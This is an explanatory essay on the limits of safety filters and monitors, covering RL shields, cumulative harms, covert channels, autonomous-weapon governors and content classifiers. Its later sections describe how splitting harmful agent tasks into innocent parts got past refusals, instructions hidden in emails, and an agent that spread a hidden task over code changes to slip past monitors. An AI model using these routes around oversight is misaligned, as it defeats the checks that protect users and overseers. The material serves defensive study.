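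The more common solution is to leave the filter on during training, so that the policy learns with the filter's corrections as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for perfect filters, which block an action if and only if it would leave the largest possible safe set. With such a filter, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment and runs with the same filter gets as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The theorem does not cover the selection effect, because a perfect filter has no errors to find.

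Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect substitutes on a simulated car. One filter used a learned estimate of safety, and the other simulated the fallback until the car had stopped. Training with the simulated fallback produced no violations in five runs of each task. Training with the learned estimate produced some violations, but fewer than training without a filter.

Leaving the filter on also improves performance. In Zhang and colleagues' car simulation, the policy's return was 19.2 when it trained through the filter and 9.0 when it did not. But a policy can get a high return while doing little of the control itself. In one test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy balanced a pendulum with a fixed interval between its commands. The filter intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the conventional backup controller did most of the balancing.

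### When the filter goes away

Researchers can detect a policy's reliance on the filter by switching it off. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so perfect tracking would break the rule. Whenever the filter corrected an action, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the correction from the reward. The highest possible return was 250.

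| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy flew well only because the filter corrected it. With a weight of 10, it flew equally well on average without the filter, but scored 3.4 points below the best result. Every policy, even those with the heaviest penalty, still broke the limits once the filter was off. The return measures only how closely the drone follows its path, so it can stay the same when removing the filter makes the drone less safe.

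Policies trained with a filter do not always come to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies on a pendulum task and two docking tasks, and tested each with and without its filter. With one type of learning algorithm and filter, docking in two dimensions succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. When training penalized interventions, the success rates were 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it, and on the pendulum the filter made no difference. Whether a policy came to rely on the filter depended partly on the random numbers used in its training, so engineers who plan to remove the filter later need to test the particular policy they will use.

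Most of the policies that did best without a filter had trained without one and been penalized for breaking the rules. When training must be safe, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield on a gradually shrinking share of steps, so that the policy starts to experience the consequences of its own unsafe choices. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train with both a filter and a reward for respecting the barrier condition, then remove the filter. They report that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world. Without the filter, though, the robot's safety depends on the policy's behaviour, which the filter was supposed to remove the need to verify.

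### Reducing the incentive

Penalties for interventions are popular because they work well in training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarked several ways of using a filter's corrections in training, and penalties gave the best results. But they apply only to actions that the filter refuses or changes, so the policy receives no penalty for an unsafe action that the filter wrongly accepts. Penalties may still help indirectly, because a policy that varies its actions while learning will trigger fewer corrections if it keeps some distance from the boundary of what the filter accepts.

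Training with the filter has a similar limit. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. The policy therefore adapts to the filter's verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. If real violations also reduce the training reward, this gives the policy an incentive to avoid unsafe actions that the filter would allow. Zhang and colleagues' reward covers only the task, so it provides no such incentive. Their filter instead keeps learning from the policy's actions, so unsafe actions that get through can become training data for the next version.

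An engineer could also widen the margin as the planner searches harder. In the worked example, keeping the chance of an unsafe choice at 0.2% requires a margin of 0.14 for one candidate, 0.30 for a hundred, 0.41 for ten thousand and 0.51 for a million. With a margin of 0.51, the filter refuses about half of all safe actions. The margin grows this slowly only because large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Suppose the filter also gave one candidate in a thousand a perfect score regardless of its safety. Half of those candidates would be unsafe, and a planner with 10,000 candidates would find at least one of the unsafe ones 99% of the time, however wide the margin. The engineer would also need to know how many independent attempts the planner makes, which is hard to count for a policy after a long training run.

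These calculations don't apply if the planner gains nothing by approaching the boundary. If reward in the worked example had nothing to do with safety, the most rewarding accepted action would be unsafe 4% of the time, whether the planner considered a hundred candidates or a million. Oh and colleagues' two tasks differ in roughly this way. In one, the car earned more by driving fast around a circle close to the walls, so pursuing reward made it more likely to hit a wall. In the other, it had to reach a goal, and the shortest path often avoided every obstacle without the filter's help. Designers can sometimes choose a task of the second kind, for example by drawing a drone's route well inside its permitted area. They have less choice when the machine's purpose requires speed or closeness to people.

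## Which harms can a filter not see one action at a time?

Most of the failures so far began with an action that the filter misjudged, but harm can also build up from actions that it judged correctly. Suppose a shelf can hold 20 kg, and a robot's filter lets it put any item under 5 kg on the shelf. Five items of 4.5 kg each pass, and the shelf breaks under 22.5 kg. A more accurate scale would not have helped, because every item does weigh less than 5 kg. The filter checks only the item's weight, so it gives the same verdict for an empty shelf as for one that already holds 18 kg, much like a latent that merges two different situations.

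The obvious fix is to add the total load to the situation abstraction. The filter then refuses the fifth item, because 18 + 4.5 is more than 20. For this to work, the engineer has to know that total weight is what breaks the shelf, and the filter has to register everything anyone puts on or takes off the shelf. Small errors also matter more. If the scale reads 10% low, the filter can record 20 kg when the shelf is carrying 22.2 kg.

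### When one total is not enough

A filter can easily keep ten totals for ten shelves, but the problem is harder when harm depends on which things are combined. A cleaning robot with 30 products in its cupboard can combine them in 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three, and over a billion ways in all. Someone has to work out which combinations are dangerous. A rule against every untested combination would be safe, but it might limit the robot to one product at a time.

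The engineer may also have the filter track the wrong total. If the robot lines up 18 kg of items along the shelf's front edge, their leverage may pull the brackets out of the wall, even though the load is within the weight limit. The filter would need to track each item's position as well as its weight, and an engineer who has only seen shelves break under too much weight may not think of that.

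Some harms depend on totals that no single filter can compute. If two robots share the shelf and each filter counts only its own robot's items, each robot can add 18 kg. A fixed budget of 10 kg per robot prevents this by limiting each robot to two items, for 18 kg altogether. But when one robot is away for repairs, the other still has to stop at 9 kg. If the engineer doesn't know how many robots may use the shelf, no fixed budget above zero is safe. A filter also misses the total if it resets its count every morning while the items stay on the shelf.

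### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Computer security has a theory of these limits. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems belong to this class. A run is the whole sequence of steps from the start of the program, and a rule can only be enforced in this way if it meets three conditions:

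- Each run passes or fails by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- A run that has already broken the rule cannot become acceptable later, because the program might stop before it gets that far.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. They state that some bad thing never happens.

The shelf's weight limit is a safety property, so a filter with memory can in principle enforce it. Such a filter can also enforce Schneider's example rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. Reading and sending are each harmless alone, so the monitor only has to remember whether a read has occurred. Other rules need more memory. A running sum, for example, can grow without limit, although Schneider expected real security rules to need only modest storage.

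He also points out that the rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any hidden deep in the system. Some safety properties also can't be enforced by a monitor. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing.

Several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. This is convenient for ten separate shelves, but it does not help the two robots that share a shelf, because limiting each robot to adding 20 kg still permits 40 kg in total.

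Halting also cannot make good things happen. If a customer has paid and the seller does nothing, stopping the seller will not deliver the goods. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor could hold the payment until the goods arrive and then pass it on, as an escrow service does. At the shelf, it could remove one item before letting the robot add another.

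Ligatti and colleagues require an effective monitor to produce only runs that obey the rule, and to preserve the meaning of runs that already obeyed it. Meeting both requirements is difficult if the program needs an immediate response to an action the monitor is holding back. The monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a password it lacks, or block a device that the program controls directly. Even a monitor that can edit actions works on only one run at a time.

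### Rules about runs that did not happen

Suppose a household robot opens and closes the curtains, and passers-by must not be able to tell from them whether anyone is home. One evening the family is in and the robot closes the curtains at eight. This reveals that somebody is home if the robot would have left them open in an empty house, but it reveals nothing if the robot would have closed them at eight either way. The record of that evening is the same in both cases, so a monitor that has only this record cannot tell whether the robot broke the rule.

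*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines hyperproperties as rules about the whole set of runs a system can produce. Rules about information flow are the main example. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds robustness, which concerns how a system would have behaved under slightly different conditions.

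A veto can cause the harm that these rules are meant to prevent. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that they must not depend on the secret. Removing all the runs except those that output the secret makes the program break the rule, though it does nothing new. Similarly, a robot that opens or closes the curtains at random doesn't reveal whether anyone is home. If a filter stops it from leaving them open in an empty house, as a precaution against burglars, open curtains prove that someone is in. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs never breaks one.

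Designers usually work around the problem with a stricter rule that a monitor can check within one run, such as closing the curtains at eight every evening. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. Such rules cause false positives. For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

Finkbeiner's survey also describes ways to monitor hyperproperties directly. A monitor that compares recorded evenings could notice that the robot closes the curtains at eight only when people are home. But a record without violations doesn't prove that the robot follows the rule, because the rule applies to every possible evening.

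### Confinement and side channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it needs this data to work and can leak it in several ways. It can leave the data in storage that the owner reads later, or encode it in a legitimate output, such as the amount on the customer's bill. It can also use covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all. For instance, the program might vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed.

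Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson called it impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one. He thought the number of channels was large but finite, and doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

For the channels the customer does know about, Lampson proposes letting the customer determine what goes into them, for example by working out the bill in advance from published prices. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Restricting the form of the bill might reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits per job, but like the 5 kg limit per item, this doesn't limit the total. At 20 bits a job, a program that repeatedly receives the same 256-bit key could leak all of it in 13 jobs.

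Machines that act in the physical world have the same weakness, and it is not limited to information. A side channel is any route by which an action has effects missing from the environment model. The action changes a variable in the real state that the model leaves out, and the harm depends on that variable.

A warehouse might use robots whose filters each track position, speed and distance to people. The robots charge from a circuit that can supply 3.6 kW and also runs a 0.3 kW medicine refrigerator. Each robot draws 1.2 kW while charging, so two can charge at once, for a total load of 2.7 kW. A third brings the load to 3.9 kW, which trips the circuit breaker, and the medicines get warm. None of the robots has come near a person or exceeded its speed limit, and the filters may have predicted every movement exactly.

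A longer memory would have saved the shelf, but it does not help here, because a year of positions and speeds contains no record of the load on the circuit. Somebody has to add that variable to the model. Even then, power use can cause a different harm by leaking information. Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list power consumption among the covert channels. Anyone who can read the warehouse's electricity meter may learn when the robots are busy, and a limit of 3.6 kW does not prevent this.

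### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have a version of the shelf problem. A user can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks, such as financial crime and tampering with audit records. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when they received each one whole. When they received the same tasks in parts, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them, and the share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent refused few tasks even when they were whole.

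The researchers also gave the parts, one by one, to three content classifiers, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. In a sample of 150 parts, human judgments matched each classifier's at least 94% of the time. The classifiers were therefore mostly right about individual parts, just as the first filter was right that each item weighed under 5 kg. The tasks had six parts on average. If each part independently had a 3% chance of being flagged, a six-part task would have about a 17% chance of at least one flag.

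These figures come from tasks that the researchers designed to be divisible, so they don't show how much real misuse takes this form. But Kothamasu and colleagues cite a real case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their operation into separate subtasks for an AI agent.

### How much does a memory recover?

The agents in that experiment started each part with no record of the earlier ones. In theory, a filter that reads everything could prevent any harm that consists of a known combination of observed actions. Avoiding such a combination is a safety property, which a monitor with enough memory can enforce.

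*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well this works on about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. In some, the user divided up a harmful task, and in others the harmful instruction was hidden in something the agent read, such as an email. The monitors were language models. The table gives the results for one of them, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

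| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks flagged | Divided tasks with a well-timed first flag | Hidden instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| Whole conversation; the overall intent | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

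Memory clearly helps. Reading the whole conversation raised detection of divided tasks from 78% to 94% in the fairest comparison, which is between the two monitors that judge the agent's action. The 78% seems surprisingly high, given that classifiers found almost nothing wrong with Kothamasu and colleagues' requests. One likely reason is that Pramod and colleagues looked at what the agent did rather than what the user asked. In many of their conversations, the agent did something openly harmful, such as sending a fraudulent email, so the harm was not purely cumulative.

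A monitor's accuracy depends as much on what it judges as on what it reads. The monitor that looked for harmful intent was the best at detecting divided tasks, but it performed close to chance on hidden instructions, where its lowest possible false-positive rate was 63%. Testing it only on divided tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

Every monitor's timing was poor on divided tasks, mostly because the first flag came too early. An early veto prevents the harm, but it often stops the user at a preparatory step, when the evidence may fit an innocent project equally well. With most of the language models tested, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent itself refused at the first harmful step.

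A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for most services. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, a monitor that detects 96% of harmful ones would flag 96 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes.

All these conversations were synthetic, and a single language model wrote both the agent's side and the tools' replies. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary. They also cite a 2026 study in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a software project. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

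Such a monitor has to connect the pieces even when they arrive in separate conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. The paper measured the probability that the filter ranks a harmful user above a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. Adding the memory raised this probability from 71% to 86% when a large language model was the judge, but only from 76% to 79% when the judge was a smaller model trained for the purpose. False positives rose considerably for every classifier tested when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

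Each account has its own memory, and Brown and colleagues assume that each user keeps the same account. A person with several accounts, or with accounts at several companies, poses the same problem as the two robots at the shelf. Companies could pool their records, but then each would learn what the others' customers ask, which most customers would consider a harm in itself.

Budgets can prevent some of these harms because they limit a total, whatever each action is for. If an agent may spend at most €500 a month, it cannot lose €5,000 in a month through a hundred payments of €50, even if every payment looks sensible. The budget has to be enforced at a point that all payments pass through, such as the bank, so that it covers every agent and session. Budgets also work only for harms that grow with something measurable. A limit of one megabyte a day on outgoing data would slow down the theft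 of a large database, but it would not stop the theft of a password, which takes up fewer than a hundred bytes.

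## What must an ethical governor know about the scene?

The ethical governor that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan designed in 2009 needs a detailed description of the scene, because the same missile strike may be lawful against a tank and a war crime against an ambulance. A spending limit, by contrast, works without any information about what each payment is for. The prototype governor controlled a simulated drone whose planner proposed to attack every enemy target it identified.

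### From inputs to a verdict

In each cycle, the governor converts its inputs into short logical statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". These statements are its situation abstraction. Some inputs come from sensors, but most come from people or databases.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Type of target, and how certain the identification is | Sensors; the design also allows for updates from a military network |
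| Position of the target | Sensors |
| Hospitals, cemeteries and other protected places | Map data and outside intelligence |
| Effectiveness and damage radius of each weapon | Database |
| Laws of war | Database that nobody can change without special "two-key" permission |
| Kill zones and rules of engagement | People, for each mission |
| Certainty required for each type of target | People, before the mission |
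| Military necessity of the target, from 1 to 5 | People |

The check runs only if somebody has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, present a companion prototype that advises the operator about this responsibility before the mission. The governor then takes four steps:

1. It compares the certainty of the identification with the required level. If the certainty is too low, the drone holds fire, and it could manoeuvre for a better look.
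2. It checks every prohibition. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack.
3. It checks the obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must apply, so the governor refuses an attack that nothing forbids but no order requires.
4. It estimates the collateral damage.

The governor starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would neutralize the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and calculates building damage and casualties for the rest. It keeps the least destructive position and looks up whether the target's military necessity justifies that much damage. Necessity level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the damage is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon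 qualifies, the drone holds fire. The designers describe these limits and the weapon data as hypothetical.

### A clinic that is not on the map

Suppose the drone finds a small enemy convoy in a kill zone, 400 feet from a clinic, and the military necessity is 2. In the prototype's data, the GBU-12 bomb is 90% effective against such a convoy. It can hit vehicles within 1,000 feet of where it lands, damage buildings within 500 feet and kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A bomb that lands close enough to hit the convoy is therefore at most 1,400 feet from the clinic, which puts the patients in danger. If the governor rates that as more than low collateral damage, it rejects the bomb. It then evaluates the Hellfire missile and permits it instead, because the missile endangers civilians only within 20 feet, though it is just 20% effective.

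Now suppose the clinic opened last week and is missing from the map. The sensors still identify the convoy correctly, and the governor applies the same correct rules without arithmetic errors, but this time it permits the bomb. If the bomb lands on the convoy, it damages the clinic.

An error about the target's identity can corrupt several steps at once. If the trucks carry refugees but the classifier labels them an enemy convoy with 95% confidence, the identification passes a 90% threshold. The governor then counts the refugees as combatants and leaves their deaths out of its estimate of civilian casualties. The threshold blocks attacks only when the classifier's confidence is low, so it does not catch this error. The designers acknowledge a "major assumption" in their work, that machines will be able to identify targets accurately in war and measure their own uncertainty.

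Some missing inputs stop an attack, but others let it proceed. Without an identification, the certainty stays below the threshold and the drone holds fire. But a prohibition blocks an attack only if its condition is true. If the software treats every statement it lacks as false, as simple logic programs often do, a nearby clinic that is missing from the map won't block the attack. A more cautious governor would require positive evidence that no protected buildings are nearby, such as a survey from the past day. It would also refuse many lawful attacks in places that nobody had surveyed recently.

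### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan ran the governor in various simulated situations and describe two in detail. In one, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The planner proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release position from which the bomb damages neither building, although it may kill the people in the taxi.

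In both scenarios, the drone had already identified the target correctly and the governor had the right information about the surroundings, so the demonstrations tested only whether the software could apply rules to an accurate description. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) list Arkin's work among the simulation-based studies of robot ethics and knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles. Hyman wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that it was "anyone's guess" whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the architecture.

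### A robot that simulates consequences

A hunting drone usually loses little by holding fire, but in other situations doing nothing causes harm. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that watches a person walk towards a hole. If the robot stands still, it stays safe but the person falls in. If it moves into the person's path, they may collide at low speed, which is the least dangerous outcome for the person.

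The researchers built a small wheeled robot, A, with a "consequence engine" that compares such outcomes. A second robot, H, stood in for the person and could not detect the hole. Every half second, a simulator tested about 30 possible moves for A and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose among the moves that were safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that left H in the least danger. Unlike a veto filter, the engine can send A on a rescue that its ordinary controller would not have attempted.

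When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A intercepted it in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The researchers then added a third robot, H2, so that two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved at least one robot about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, or roughly 16 runs with one rescue, three with two, and 14 with none.

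A often failed because its simulator predicted the same danger for both robots and the engine had no rule for choosing between them. In one run, A tried to save both and reached neither. A succeeded more often than the researchers expected because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one robot's danger first. The 58% success rate reflects this random variation as well as the robot's design. The researchers could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought it should be based on ethics rather than engineering.

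The simulator was also much simpler than the real world. It assumed that H would continue in a straight line at a constant speed. This caused few problems, because H covered only about 3.5 cm between updates and each update started from its actual position. Those positions came from an external motion-tracking system, not from A's own sensors, so the experiment is weak evidence about perception. The hole existed only in software, and the researchers had programmed the surroundings into the simulator in advance, so A could not respond if they changed. The rescue also relied on H's collision avoidance, which turned H away from the hole when A got in its way. A person might walk around the robot instead. In his own account, *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

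### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft. No ethical governor was involved, but the cases are relevant because software classified what the radar detected, and people and machines used that classification to decide whether to fire.

On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent.

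One of Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as hostile was the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Allied aircraft carried a transponder to answer it, but the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. A second type of code might have identified the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. Patriot treated a missing input as evidence that the target was hostile, whereas the ethical governor holds fire if it cannot identify a target.

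A missing reply was weak evidence that a target was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the main identification system had performed very poorly. It counted about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If one in a hundred allied flights had failed to reply, that would have been about 410 flights, far more than the number of enemy missiles.

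The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. A US investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that they had followed the rules but blamed the rules for not protecting friendly aircraft from this kind of misclassification.

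Accounts of the second case differ. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. Since the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once. Hawley thinks that the missile found the F/A-18 while searching for a target that did not exist.

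The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to an official investigation, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's version, one person removed the safeguard without realizing it, whereas in the official version several checks failed together, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

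The two aircraft were lost in about 41,000 flights, an error rate of roughly one in 20,000. But by Hawley's count, they were two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. The share is high because enemy missiles were rare. For the same reason, most of a misuse monitor's refusals are mistakes when few conversations are harmful.

Hawley traces part of the problem to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Engineers adapted its firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode, although Patriot operates lower down, where the radar picture is more crowded and ambiguous. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That made further accidents less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Iraq fired no more of them, so nobody learned what harm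 the new rule would have done.

### Would a machine judge better than a soldier?

Arkin argues that future robots may be able to tell legitimate targets from others better than soldiers can, "despite the current state of the art". His standard is human performance in war, which is often poor. An unmanned aircraft could also wait for more information where a soldier would fire to protect himself.

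People do mistake friendly forces for enemies. In the 2003 campaign, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy jet and shot it down, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that rushed training and failed equipment contributed, so the error was not purely human. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down the three jets in March 2026, though officials had not confirmed this. These cases show that the human standard is far from perfect, but they do not provide an error rate for a machine to beat.

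Critics of autonomous weapons argue that the two central rules are hard to encode. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A soldier who surrenders becomes protected, and a civilian who takes up arms can lose protection, so a person's status may depend on intentions that a camera cannot record. The governor has a rule for targets that surrender or are wounded. The rule is a few lines of code, but it depends on a perception system that can recognize a surrender, and someone still has to build that system.

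The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the wider battle. The governor uses a list of the damage permitted at each level of necessity. The list makes its decisions consistent, but the people who write the list and assign the target its level of necessity make the moral judgment.

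The funeral scenario shows how a rule can give an acceptable verdict for an incidental reason. The governor holds fire because of the cemetery, not because of the funeral. If the mourners walked onto a road in the same kill zone, the prohibition would no longer apply, even if the soldiers' families were walking with them. A designer could add a rule about funerals, but the governor would need a way to recognize a funeral.

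Hawley, who does not oppose automated weapons, calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators have to handle these cases, if they have enough time and expertise. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at staying alert while supervising a machine that is nearly always right.

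A learned model could avoid part of the encoding problem, because it can learn from examples to recognize differences that nobody knows how to write down as rules. The evidence that it works would be its error rate on test scenes, as for a content classifier. For distinction, investigators can sometimes establish the correct answer afterwards by finding out who was in the trucks. For proportionality, two experienced officers who know all the facts may still disagree about the same scene, which leaves no agreed answer for counting the model's errors.

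## What do content classifiers miss when the form of the input changes?

A content classifier's only guarantee is its error rate on a set of test prompts, and that rate may not hold when people make the same request in another style, language or script.

### From text to a score

The simplest classifiers give each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in harmful training examples than in harmless ones, and add up the weights of the words in a prompt.

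Guard models are language models trained to screen text. A guard model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. Its layers combine these lists into new lists, called activations, that reflect the surrounding text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Reconstructed* that existing guard models then predict one more token, the verdict. The score is the probability of the verdict "unsafe".

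A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that the language model answering the user has already computed. If h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, the score is

score = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the constant b and the weights w, one for each number in h. The function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The activations are the probe's situation abstraction, as the latent was for the robot with the pan of wax.

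All these classifiers learn to separate two sets of examples, and any feature that distinguishes the sets helps, even if it is unrelated to harm. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guard models a few words at a time and found that the score often jumped from low to nearly certain at a single phrase. In one example, the phrase was "credit card details", and moving it to another part of the prompt could reverse the verdict. The guard model WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

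Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable a text's words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. It correctly classified 88% of the alarming but harmless prompts. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 score was 84.9 out of 100, against 84.8 for WildGuard. The method therefore reduced one kind of false positive without making the classifier much more accurate overall.

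### Leaving a dataset out

Developers usually mix several public datasets of prompts, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one. He held out each dataset in turn from a collection of 105,000 prompts and pooled the results.

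His main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For probes on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 on left-out datasets, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change the order of the scores. Some of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained probes, which can have slightly different scales.

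The results also varied widely between datasets. On the Enron business emails, which are all harmless, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the probe wrongly flagged about one email in six. On another dataset it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, but a probe on a small Qwen model detected none. A developer with only the usual test results could not have predicted which dataset would cause problems.

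One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets in the test contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A probe can predict the label for prompts from such a dataset by recognizing the dataset's typical layout. Fomin showed that the datasets are easy to recognize by training a separate classifier to identify which one a prompt came from, which it did with 96.6% accuracy.

He also searched for individual shortcuts in two of the language models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. He took the 50 features with the largest weights and counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if it lost at least half its weight when he left out some dataset. By this definition, 28% of the top features were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in a Gemma model. Other cutoffs gave figures from 14% to 56%.

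When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts he had found in Llama, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard corrections, such as giving some examples more weight, improved the results by at most 0.7 points.

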